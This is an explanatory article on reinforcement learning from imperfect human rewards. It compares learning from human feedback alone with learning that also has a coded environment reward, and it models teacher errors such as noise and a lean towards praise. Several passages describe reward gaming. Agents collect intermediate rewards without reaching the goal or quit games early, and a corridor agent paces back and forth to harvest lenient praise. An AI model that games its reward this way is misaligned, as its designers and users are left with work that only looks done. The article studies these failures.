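# Reinforcement learning from imperfect human rewards, with and without an environment reward

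## Reinforcement learning and the kinds of feedback a person can give

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment (a game, a simulated factory, a table with a robot arm on it), receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. In most textbook problems, code computes the reward, for example from a game's score or a sensor that detects whether a part is in its box. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person watches the agent and reacts to what it does. The agent learns from those reactions, sometimes combined with the coded reward and sometimes on their own.

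People give feedback more slowly than code does, and they make mistakes. Whether the agent also receives a coded reward largely determines how much harm a mistake does and whether the agent can detect it.

The idea of a person giving the reward is older than the deep neural networks now used in most of this work. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" in which a pain stimulus cancelled a machine's tentative settings and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list work by Isbell and colleagues from 2001 and by Knox and Stone from 2009 among the early methods that learned directly from human rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, suggests in passing that a can-collecting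 robot might get a negative reward when somebody yells at it.

### A corridor of five cells

Take a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 1, and the goal is cell 5. On each step the agent moves one cell left or one cell right; a move left from cell 1 runs into the wall and leaves it where it was. Every step costs 1, except the step that reaches the goal, which pays +10 instead. An episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, ends at the goal or after ten steps, whichever comes first. An agent that never arrives has paid for ten steps and finishes at −10. An agent that walks straight to the right needs four steps and earns

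−1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7.

An agent that reaches the goal on step *n* earns 11 − *n*, so each extra step lowers its total by one. Even if it arrives on the tenth and last step, it finishes with 1, well above −10.

The corridor is a small Markov decision process, which is the formal object that nearly all work in reinforcement learning starts from. It has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, here the five cells;
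- a set of actions *A*, here left and right;
- a transition function *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of landing in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. In the corridor every move works, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), the immediate payment for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

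"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the design of the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The corridor as described slightly violates this requirement, because an agent in cell 3 has worse prospects with one step left than with seven. To satisfy it, the state would have to include the number of steps used as well as the cell. The arithmetic below leaves out the step count, which is harmless as long as enough steps remain to reach the goal.

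The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from some moment *t* onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

With γ = 1 all rewards count in full, and the straight walk has a return of 7. With γ = 0.9 the same walk has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, because the +10 comes three steps after the first reward. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction in cells 1 to 3. Tasks that never end need γ below 1 to keep the sum finite, but the corridor task always ends, so γ = 1 works here.

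The penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to reach the goal quickly. Without it, every route through the corridor that arrived within ten steps would earn 10. One of the textbook chapter's exercises describes a robot in a maze that gets +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discount, and asks why it fails to improve. Under this reward, a slow escape earns as much as a fast one. The chapter generally advises that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

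### Policies, values and Q-learning

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each action, written π(*a* | *s*). In the corridor, the policy "always go right" has a return of 7. The policy "toss a coin in every cell" reaches the goal within ten steps in about 34% of episodes, and its average return is about −5.3.

The action-value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) makes it possible to compare single actions. For a given policy π it is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state *s*, takes action *a* once, and follows π from then on:

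$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

If the agent acts as well as possible after that first action, the result is the optimal action-value function, *Q*\*. In the corridor, with γ = 1, simple counting gives its values:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Left | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

An agent that knew this table would only need to take the action with the larger number in each cell. The immediate rewards alone would not be enough to choose by, because in cell 3 a step left and a step right both give a reward of −1 and differ only in their consequences.

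The difference between reward and value also matters when a person gives the feedback. Suppose a teacher says "good" when the agent steps right from cell 3. The reward for that step was −1, and it would have been −1 in the other direction too. The teacher said "good" because she looked ahead to the goal, so her feedback is closer in kind to an entry in the table above than to *R*(*s*, *a*). An agent that treats it as *R*(*s*, *a*) misinterprets her, even if her judgement is perfect.

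An agent does not start out with the table, and usually it does not know the transition probabilities from which to compute it. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values from experience. *Learning to Play* (2026) places it among the model-free methods, those that learn how to act without first building a model of the environment. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in *s′*, the agent changes one entry:

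$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the new estimate of the step's value (the reward plus the best estimate available from the new state) minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the previous estimate moves towards the new one.

Suppose all the estimates begin at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks straight to the goal. The last step gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so the estimate for going right in cell 4 rises from 0 to 5. The estimates for going right in cells 1, 2 and 3 all fall to −0.5, because when the agent took those steps it knew only the penalty for each step. If the agent makes the same walk again, the step from cell 3 leads to a cell that now has a positive estimate, so the estimate for that step rises from −0.5 to 1.75. The estimates for cells 1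 and 2 still don't reflect the +10, which spreads back towards the start by at most one cell per walk.

The agent also has to explore, which means taking actions to learn about them. If it always takes the action with the highest current estimate, it learns nothing about the others, and one unlucky early estimate can permanently keep it from choosing the best action. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate the rest of the time.

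Random exploration is tolerable in a five-cell corridor, where an agent that chooses its moves by coin toss reaches the goal about a third of the time. In a longer corridor its chances shrink quickly, and until it first reaches the goal, every action seems only to lose reward. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list this among the reasons for involving a person, because learning from sparse rewards takes a great deal of experience and someone who knows the task can guide exploration or help an agent that is stuck.

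### Five forms of human input

Now suppose a teacher watches the agent in the corridor and says "good" or "bad" after each step. If she understands the task and pays attention, she says "good" to every step right and "bad" to every step left, so the agent receives four "goods" on the straight walk.

That is one form of input among several. The table gives the five that matter most in this field.

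| Form | What the person does | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Judges something the agent has just done, as good or bad or with a score | The agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3 and the teacher says "good" |
| Preference | Chooses the better of two or more pieces of behaviour | The teacher watches recordings of a four-step walk and an eight-step walk and picks the four-step one |
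| Corrective action | Names the action the agent should have taken | The agent steps left from cell 3 and the teacher says "right" |
| Intervention | Takes control while the agent is acting | The agent turns back at cell 3; the teacher seizes the joystick and drives it to cell 5 |
| Demonstration | Performs the task herself | Before training starts, the teacher drives from cell 1 to cell 5 while the agent records her moves |

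Evaluative feedback can cover a single step or a whole episode, as *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes in its definition. Rating every step is tedious, but it makes learning easier for the agent. If the person gives only one quick rating for the whole episode, the agent has to work out which steps were responsible for it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this trade-off in much the same terms.

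There is good reason to separate preferences from evaluative feedback, although *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) treats them as one kind of it. "Good" is an absolute judgement, so the teacher has to apply the same standard from one day to the next, whereas a preference includes its own point of comparison. People generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, and comparisons suffer less from inconsistency. But each comparison conveys little. A teacher who prefers the eight-step walk to one that never arrives has not told the agent that eight steps is a poor result.

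*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a corrective action as a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ such that the changed version, ξ + Δξ, is better than the original. A correction therefore gives the agent more than a preference between the two versions, because it also supplies the better one, which the agent might have taken a long time to find. The person can give the correction in words or physically, for instance by pushing a robot arm to where it should have gone.

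An intervention resembles an early correction, but Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish the two by what the agent can observe afterwards. When the teacher corrects a finished episode, the record contains both the agent's version and hers. If she takes over at cell 3 instead, nobody finds out what the agent would have done next, or whether it would have turned round by itself.

Demonstrations are not a response to the agent's behaviour, and they require the most skill, because the person has to be able to do the task. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, gives the example of flying: a pilot can demonstrate it, while a layperson can still give positive or negative feedback or say which of two flights was better. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and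 that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

The list is not complete. People also give feedback in free-form language, or without meaning to, through their faces and gestures.

### Human reward, environment reward and reward models

An environment reward is one that the task computes, such as a game score or the output of a success detector, with no person judging each step. The −1s and the +10 in the corridor are an environment reward. Somebody has to write the reward, which is why Taylor argues that all reinforcement learning has a human in the loop, but it then runs without that person. A human reward is any signal from a person that the agent treats as a measure of how good its behaviour was. Evaluative feedback and preferences fit this definition directly. Corrections, interventions and demonstrations mainly show the agent what to do, but a designer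 can also turn them into a human reward, for example by counting every intervention as a "bad" rating.

An agent in a simulator may take millions of steps. If a person had to judge each one, the agent could learn no faster than the person could respond. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people find it hard to give consistent numbers for single actions. The usual solution is a reward model, which is trained on the feedback the person has already given and predicts what human reward she would give to other behaviour. The agent can then train on these predictions when the person isn't giving feedback.

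The corridor has only eight combinations of cell and direction to judge. The teacher's "good" is recorded as +1 and her "bad" as −1. If she has judged steps only in cells 1 and 2, a list of her verdicts has no entries for cells 3 and 4. A function that takes the step's direction as an input can learn the pattern, +1 for right and −1 for left, and apply it to those cells. In larger tasks, the function is usually a neural network, and its inputs may be camera images or pages of text. In both cases, the function can also learn patterns in the teacher's mistakes, because the feedback doesn't mark which judgments are wrong.

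In the human-only setting, the agent has no environment reward, so the person's judgements define the task. In the supplemented setting, an environment reward defines the task, and the person gives additional reward to speed up or steer the learning.

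## Where the reward comes from: the two settings and the cases between them

The two settings differ in what determines the optimal policy, the one with the highest return. In the supplemented setting, the environment reward and the transition function determine it. A teacher may help the agent reach that policy sooner or temporarily mislead it, but even a teacher with the opposite opinions would not change which policy is optimal. In the human-only setting, the optimal policy is the one the teacher would rate highest if she judged every piece of behaviour carefully, but the agent receives only the ratings she actually gives, including her mistakes.

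Suppose the teacher in the five-cell corridor is wrong only about cell 4, where she says "good" to a step left and "bad" to a step right. In the human-only setting, an agent that follows her feedback walks to cell 4, then paces between cells 3 and 4 until its ten steps run out. It collects ten "goods", whereas the straight walk to the goal would have earned three "goods" and a "bad", so pacing is the better policy on the only evidence the agent has. In the supplemented setting, the agent also receives an environment reward, which totals −10 for the pacing episode and 7 for the straight walk, whatever the teacher says.

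Having an environment reward does not by itself put a system in the supplemented setting, because the designer can combine the two signals in a way that moves the optimum. Say the agent simply adds the teacher's verdicts to the environment reward with a fixed trust *w*, so that a "good" is worth +*w* and a "bad" −*w*. An agent that paces for a while between cells 3 and 4 and then reaches the goal on step *n* collects

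$$(11 - n) + w(n - 2)$$

where the first term comes from the environment and the second from the teacher. With *w* below 1 the straight walk, *n* = 4, is still best. At *w* = 1 every arrival time gives the same total, 9. With *w* = 2 the straight walk is worth 11, while an agent that dawdles until the tenth step gets 17. The teacher's mistake has become part of the task. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, guarded against this with a design rule: the influence of human reward has to fade with time, or with repeated visits to the same states, so that the set of optimal policies stays unchanged.

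### How the surveys divide the field

Kaufmann and colleagues apply nearly the same test. Their survey includes only work in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the objective, which excludes reward shaping and other help towards a given goal. Most of the excluded work is called assisted reinforcement learning, where outside information helps the agent with a task but does not define it. Applying the test takes some care. The text of Kaufmann and colleagues' survey describes a 2020 survey by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi as focusing on rewards defined by human feedback, with no predefined environment reward, but its comparison table marks the 2020 survey as not covering human-defined objectives.

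Metz and colleagues classify feedback along nine dimensions. The last, exclusivity, resembles the division between the two settings but depends on the number of sources. Feedback is "single" if the agent learns from nothing else and "mixed" if the agent also learns from an environment reward, another person or another AI model. A household robot that learns from two residents with different tastes is therefore a mixed case in their scheme, but by the test of the optimal policy it belongs to the human-only setting, since there is no coded reward to determine which resident is right.

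Recent work keeps this division but uses different names for it. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching robots with hints such as "more to the left", separates methods that assume no environment reward from methods that use it alongside human feedback, and notes that access to the environment reward reduces the need for human data. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes additive shaping, reward replacement and "reward-adjacent" guidance. It describes classical shaping as keeping the original objective as the standard for judging the agent, which corresponds to the supplemented setting. Reward replacement is broader than the human-only setting because the new reward need not come from a person.

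Other surveys sort the research by different criteria. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) use the phase of a project in which people take part: development, learning, evaluation or deployment. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 publications on robots that work alongside people and kept 20. They grouped these by how the researchers measured the feedback, what format it had and at which stage of training they used it. These schemes are useful for planning a project or an interface, but they give little information about whether an agent has anything to check its teacher against.

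### Form, point of entry and assumed quality

Human input in both settings can be classified by the five forms in the previous section. *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a survey by Anis Najar and Mohamed Chetouani, also classifies it by timing. General advice comes before training, guidance concerns the agent's next action, and feedback concerns an action it has already taken. Metz and colleagues add, among other things, whether people volunteer input or only answer questions. If a teacher can comment whenever she likes, her silence may mean she agrees, but it can't be interpreted that way when the system asks about every episode. Whether feedback is volunteered may also affect its quality. In a virtual-reality experiment on how a robot should move around people, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback users started themselves matched their sense of safety better than feedback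 the system asked for.

A further axis is the place where feedback enters the learner. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* distinguishes four. Suppose the agent has just stepped right from cell 2 and the teacher says "good", or, in the last case, that it is standing in cell 2 and she says "go right":

- At the reward, the agent adds +1 to whatever the environment paid for the step and learns as usual. The effect spreads to earlier steps through the same update that carries the +10 back from the goal.
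- At the value, the agent raises its estimate for "right in cell 2" directly. It treats the verdict as a statement about the long run, typically with γ = 0, so nothing spreads.
- At the policy, the agent makes "right" more probable in cell 2 and leaves its value estimates alone.
- At the decision, the teacher's input settles the next action and no more. Whatever the agent learns, it learns from the consequences.

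If an agent uses the teacher's feedback as a reward signal, a wrong judgment can distort its value estimates even for state-action pairs the teacher never commented on. If it uses the feedback only to choose actions and also has an environment reward, a wrong judgment wastes a step, but the agent then sees the effect of that step in the environment reward.

An agent can learn directly from the teacher's verdicts or use them to train a model of the teacher. TAMER, an earlier method of Knox and Stone's, learns to predict the teacher's rating of each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. COACH, a later method, uses each verdict directly, as a sign that an action was better or worse than what the agent usually does under its current policy. A model also allows evaluative feedback to be used at the decision stage, because it can rate actions before they are taken. The survey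 lists no evaluative feedback at that stage, presumably because a verdict arrives after the action. In one of the combinations that Knox and Stone tried, the model of the teacher chooses the agent's action with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% per episode, so after a hundred episodes it chooses about 13% of the time.

The remaining difference is how reliable the designer assumes the feedback to be. Kaufmann and colleagues note that more direct methods can recover the reward when the source is reliable, while the usual statistical model of preferences allows for noisy answers. Some papers make the assumption through a definition. Schiavi and colleagues define a hint as the exact direction in which the true value of an action rises fastest, or as zero if the action is already optimal, so a teacher who fits the definition cannot be wrong. In their simulations, a trained agent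 or a path planner gave hints that fit this definition, and a person gave the feedback only in the final test on a real robot.

Metz and colleagues group the literature's many complaints about feedback under seven qualities: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Ease covers the time and mental effort that feedback takes. Definiteness concerns whether the system knows how uncertain the person was. Precision covers terms such as noise, repeatability and the probability of mislabelling, which roughly correspond to random error. Unbiasedness covers problems closer to systematic error, such as cognitive bias and drifting standards.

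### Rich but flawed, poor but flawless

Knox and Stone argue for using both signals because each provides something the other lacks. In chess, a typical environment reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so every move before the last earns 0 however good it was. This reward carries little information, but it is "flawless by definition" because, together with the transition function, it determines which behaviour is optimal. A human trainer considers a move's long-term effects and responds within moments, so her feedback is rich in information. It is also flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

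Knox and Stone's earlier experiments were consistent with this. They compared TAMER with ordinary reinforcement learning in Tetris and in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one. The human-trained agents performed far better in the early sessions, but many of the ordinary agents overtook them as training continued.

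The environment reward is flawless only within the decision process, where it defines which policy is optimal. It can easily differ from what its designer wanted. Retzlaff and colleagues list constructing the reward function as a human task in the development phase, so human error can enter before training begins. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that did well on the reward they were given by repeatedly collecting intermediate rewards without achieving the goal, or by leaving a game early to avoid negative rewards.

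*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) measures this gap in a small case. The task was to learn groups of paths through a two-dimensional space, and a hand-designed reward labelled the paths in place of a person. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 400 labels of their own, which took them about twenty minutes. The two kinds of label disagreed 30% of the time. The researchers attribute some of this to randomness in both annotators, and more of it to their different standards. The code rejected paths that came close to a target region but stayed outside it, while people often accepted them. The disagreement rate doesn't show which labels were wrong, because that depends on whether the edge of the region mattered.

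The claim that human reward is rich also needs qualifying, because a binary verdict carries at most one bit. That is enough to settle the direction in the corridor, where there are only two, but with a hundred possible actions, a "bad" rules out only one. In simulation, Schiavi and colleagues found that an agent learning billiards needed five times as many binary scores as directional hints for the same speed-up, and a walking robot needed almost ten times as many. Programs supplied all of these labels, so the comparison doesn't measure how accurately people would have given either kind.

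Knox and Stone use "rich" mainly to mean that the trainer looks ahead. Their claim holds in that sense, because in the corridor a single "good" after the first step points the agent in the right direction before it has ever reached the +10.

A typical environment reward gives the agent little information, though a designer can add rewards for progress at each step. But Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward reworked to make learning easier is often more likely to reward behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. A more informative coded reward can therefore be less faithful to the task. This is a reason to get the extra information from a person instead, provided that the person's influence fades as Knox and Stone require.

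### Cases on the border

A robot arm packs parts into boxes, and an operator presses a button after each success. The learning algorithm receives a 1 or a 0 at the end of the episode and treats it exactly like a sensor reading. This is still the human-only setting, because a person judges every attempt and the agent has no other evidence of success. If success is a physical fact, such as a part lying in a box, the engineers could count the operator's mistakes by installing a sensor later or reviewing the video, but the agent has no way to detect them. Experiments on human reward often have this structure. Knox and Stone, for instance, limit the problem TAMER addresses to tasks with a predefined performance metric so that they can evaluate the result, but TAMER itself does not use the environment reward.

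A neural network trained on the operator's past button presses can replace her. This success classifier runs without her, like a coded reward, but it learned from her labels what counts as success, so it is a reward model and the setting is still human-only. It learns her mistakes and makes others of its own. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Singh and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2019 by asking a person about new outcomes during training, which let them correct false positives, failures the classifier had accepted as successes.

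A coded proxy reward is harder to classify. Kaufmann and colleagues count it as a form of human feedback when someone writes an incomplete or inaccurate description of the task and fills the gaps after watching the agent. In other systems, the same coded reward would be taken as the environment reward. The classification depends on which signal the designers would follow if the coded reward and the person's judgements conflicted. If they would follow the coded reward, it is the environment reward and human feedback supplements it. Otherwise, the person's judgements define the task and the coded reward only helps the agent learn it.

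A system can also switch settings over time. In *CueLearner*, a model trained on a teacher's hints adjusts the agent's actions. During the agent's training, the model steers exploration in every second episode and stops after a fixed number of episodes, while the environment reward determines what the agent finally learns. After training, the same kind of model can adapt the finished policy to a user whose wishes have changed, and the user's hints then define what counts as better. Similarly, in several of the robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues review, the robot first trains on the task and then adjusts to people's feedback.

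Some rewards depend on what a person does but do not express her judgement of the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) separates rewards that people give from rewards that depend on how well the robot or its human partner performs a task. For example, a tutoring robot might earn a point whenever a pupil answers correctly. This is an environment reward, even though it depends on the pupil, because code marks the answer and the pupil does not rate the robot.

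### Rewards the agent cannot always see

In each of these cases, the agent receives every reward that is produced. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so the agent may need to ask a person to supervise it before it sees any reward.

A monitored Markov decision process combines an environment, which has states and actions as before, with a monitor that has its own state and actions. At each step, the agent chooses both an environment action and a monitor action, such as asking for supervision. The step produces an environment reward *r*ᴱ and a monitor reward *r*ᴹ, which can be, for example, a penalty for asking. The agent always sees *r*ᴹ, but it may see only the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable", instead of *r*ᴱ. The agent's environment actions can also change the monitor's state, which affects which environment rewards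 it sees later.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that an ordinary Markov decision process is a special case of a Mon-MDP, with a single monitor state and action, no monitor reward, and an agent that sees every environment reward. Its example of a "hopeless" case is the opposite extreme, in which the agent never sees an environment reward. The paper also distinguishes Mon-MDPs from the better-known partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the reward but not the full state.

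Cell 1 of the corridor could have a call button that summons a supervisor, with all rewards invisible until the agent presses it. Pressing it takes a step and gives a reward of −1, so an agent that already knew the way would never press it, but one that is still learning has to. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which the agent must take the suboptimal action of pushing a button to learn the optimal policy. It also explains why an unseen reward differs from a sparse one. The 0 for a quiet chess move is an observed reward, whereas ⊥ means that no reward was observed. If the corridor agent read ⊥ as 0, ten unsupervised steps would seem to have a total reward of 0 instead of −10, and the agent could come to prefer working unsupervised.

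*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who rewards the agent herself and then leaves. The agent no longer sees any reward, but its task has not changed, because she would still give the same rewards if she were there. This is the human-only setting with some rewards unobserved. If she were only reading out a sensor, the same mathematics would describe an environment reward that the agent sees part of the time. The example assumes that the supervisor's standards stay the same while she is away, and drifting standards are among the problems that Metz and colleagues collect from the literature.

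### The main methods by setting and point of entry

Interventions appear twice in the table because robots that learn from them may or may not also have a success signal. TAMER+RL is Knox and Stone's name for their combinations of TAMER with an environment reward.

| Where the feedback enters | Human-only setting | Supplemented setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Preference learning with a reward model; success classifiers trained on human labels; an operator's success button | Reward shaping, which adds human reward to the environment reward |
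| Value | TAMER | Versions of TAMER+RL that start or adjust the value estimates with predicted human ratings |
| Policy | COACH | Policy shaping |
| Single decisions, including exploration | Adjusting a finished policy to a user's new wishes; interventions without a success signal | Action advice; guided exploration; interventions alongside a success detector |

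## How human rewards go wrong, and how the errors are modelled

Each method in the table above assumes some relationship between a teacher's feedback and good behaviour. People break these assumptions by pressing the wrong button, answering the same question differently the second time, reacting late, staying silent, praising too readily, changing their standards, losing concentration or misunderstanding the task. Some of these flaws produce random error, which is equally likely whatever the person is judging and averages out with more feedback. Others produce systematic error, which recurs for particular states, actions or kinds of behaviour, and more feedback only reinforces it.

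### Wrong labels and constant consistency

Suppose the corridor teacher understands the task perfectly but presses the wrong button with probability *e*, whatever the agent has just done. A step right deserves +1. The agent receives +1 with probability 1 − *e* and −1 with probability *e*, so the average label is

$$(1-e)(+1) + e(-1) = 1 - 2e$$

By the same calculation, a step left averages −(1 − 2*e*). With *e* = 0.4, steps right average +0.2 and steps left −0.2. The difference is a fifth of what it would be without errors, but steps right still average higher, so an agent with enough labels will still prefer to go right, though it may need many. A single label is correct 60% of the time, the majority of 25 labels for the same step about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels about 98% of the time. At *e* = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above that steps left average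 higher than steps right.

Research on policy shaping usually describes the teacher by her consistency *C*, which here equals 1 − *e*. Shane Griffith and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2013, gave their simulated teacher a second parameter, the response likelihood *L*, which is the probability that she comments on an action. A teacher with *C* = 0.9 and *L* = 0.1 comments on one step in ten, and about nine of every ten comments are right. Both parameters are the same for every state and action.

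An agent that assumes a value for *C* can work out how far to believe the feedback. If it starts with no opinion about an action and has received Δ more "goods" than "bads" for it, the probability that the action is good is

$$\Pr(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues set *C* to 0.7 for all their teachers. One "good" then makes an action 70% likely to be right, two make it 84% likely, and five make it 98.6% likely. The formula counts every verdict as independent evidence. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, because a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. After the teacher who is wrong about cell 4 has said "bad" five times to the step into the goal, the agent puts the chance that this step is good at 1.4%, although all five verdicts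 come from one misconception.

### The same clip twice

One way to measure random error is to ask a person the same question twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 crowdworkers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. (In a pilot, three robotics experts did not notice the repetition.) Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

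The workers who gave binary answers repeated their first answer for 76.3% of the clips. Those who gave scores repeated the exact score for 25.2%, came within one point for 58.2%, and within two points for 77.7%. With a tolerance of two points, the difference from binary feedback was no longer statistically significant.

Two points is a generous tolerance on an 11-point scale, but binary answers also often agree by chance. A rater choosing evenly at random would repeat her own binary answer half the time and give a score within two points of her earlier one about 40% of the time. By this rough comparison, the scores compare well with the binary answers. Real raters don't use the whole scale evenly, though, so their chance agreement was probably higher than 40%.

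The binary figure also gives a rough value for *e*. If a worker holds a fixed opinion of each clip and misreports it with probability *e* each time, her two answers agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². An agreement of 76.3% corresponds to *e* ≈ 0.14, or a *C* of about 0.86, which is higher than the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. But the calculation counts a worker as correct if she misjudged a clip the same way both times. Repetition reveals only random error, so 0.86 is closer to an upper limit on consistency than to an estimate of it.

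Yu and colleagues also compared the feedback with quantities from a trained agent, including normalised action values and action rankings. They found that scores and binary feedback did not differ significantly in how well they tracked these quantities. Scoring took only slightly longer on average, at just under 30 minutes compared with about 29.5 for the binary task.

### A lean towards praise

The classic evidence on praise comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), in which 18 people played a game where they trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Participants could not tell Sophie what to do, but at any moment they could drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and +1. They earned $5 to $10 depending on how much of the recipe Sophie later completed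 alone. All but one participant taught Sophie the task.

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. This is not an error rate, because nobody recorded what a correct teacher would have sent. Most participants already leaned towards positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that Sophie had simply improved and earned the praise. Some participants said in interviews that they thought the agent would learn better from encouragement. Sophie also showed no immediate reaction to a negative reward, so people may have felt ignored and stopped sending them. The study could not separate these two explanations. According to Cederborg and colleagues, later work by Thomaz and Breazeal found that people used rewards for encouragement less when they had a separate button for it, which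 supports the encouragement explanation.

To model such a teacher, a designer needs two error rates. Let *e*₊ be the probability that she says "bad" when the right answer is "good", and *e*₋ the probability that she says "good" when the right answer is "bad". A teacher who leans towards praise has a high *e*₋ and a low *e*₊. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, work with these two rates for labels of 0 and 1. Their judge is a vision-language model that looks at a screenshot and decides whether a computer task is complete, but the algebra is the same for a person. If *r*\* is the correct label and *r̃* the one the agent receives,

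$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\, r^*$$

For labels of −1 and +1, the multiplier is the same and the constant becomes *e*₋ − *e*₊. When the two error rates are equal, the constant is zero, leaving the earlier factor of 1 − 2*e*.

The constant matters when some episodes have more steps than others, even though every step receives it. A lenient corridor teacher with *e*₊ = 0.05 and *e*₋ = 0.35 gives an average label of +0.9 for a step right and −0.3 for a step left. The straight walk has four steps right, while an episode that paces between cells 3 and 4 until time runs out has six steps right and four left.

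| Teacher | Straight walk | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 4 | 2 |
| Both error rates 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| *e*₊ = 0.05, *e*₋ = 0.35 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The last two teachers make the same number of mistakes if the agent goes left and right equally often, and both keep 60% of the signal. Only the lenient one makes pacing the better policy, so an agent without an environment reward can learn to go back and forth to collect her praise. A teacher who is too strict adds a negative constant, which gives the agent a reason to end episodes early. If all episodes have the same length, or the teacher gives one undiscounted rating per episode, the constant changes every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

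With more than two possible rewards, two error rates are no longer enough. Sumyk and Kosovan credit Wang and colleagues with the general form, published in 2020, which is a confusion matrix over reward values. It has a row for each correct reward, and the entries in the row are the probabilities of the rewards the agent might receive instead. Here is an invented matrix for a lenient teacher with three ratings:

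| Correct rating | Receives −1 | Receives 0 | Receives +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The averages are in the right order but no longer evenly spaced. Two middling steps should be worth the same as one bad step and one good one, but with this teacher the middling pair is worth 0.6 and the other pair 0.5. The agent therefore learns a slight preference for middling steps, which neither longer training nor more labels would remove. If the designers know the matrix, they can undo its effect on the average.

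A single confusion matrix also requires error rates to be the same everywhere. Sumyk and Kosovan found that their judge's error rates varied between macOS, Windows and Linux, and estimated them separately for each.

### Late rewards and early ones

The agent, Sophie, kept moving while a participant chose a reward, so the reward could arrive after Sophie had already done something else. If two rewards arrived within one step, Sophie received only the later one.

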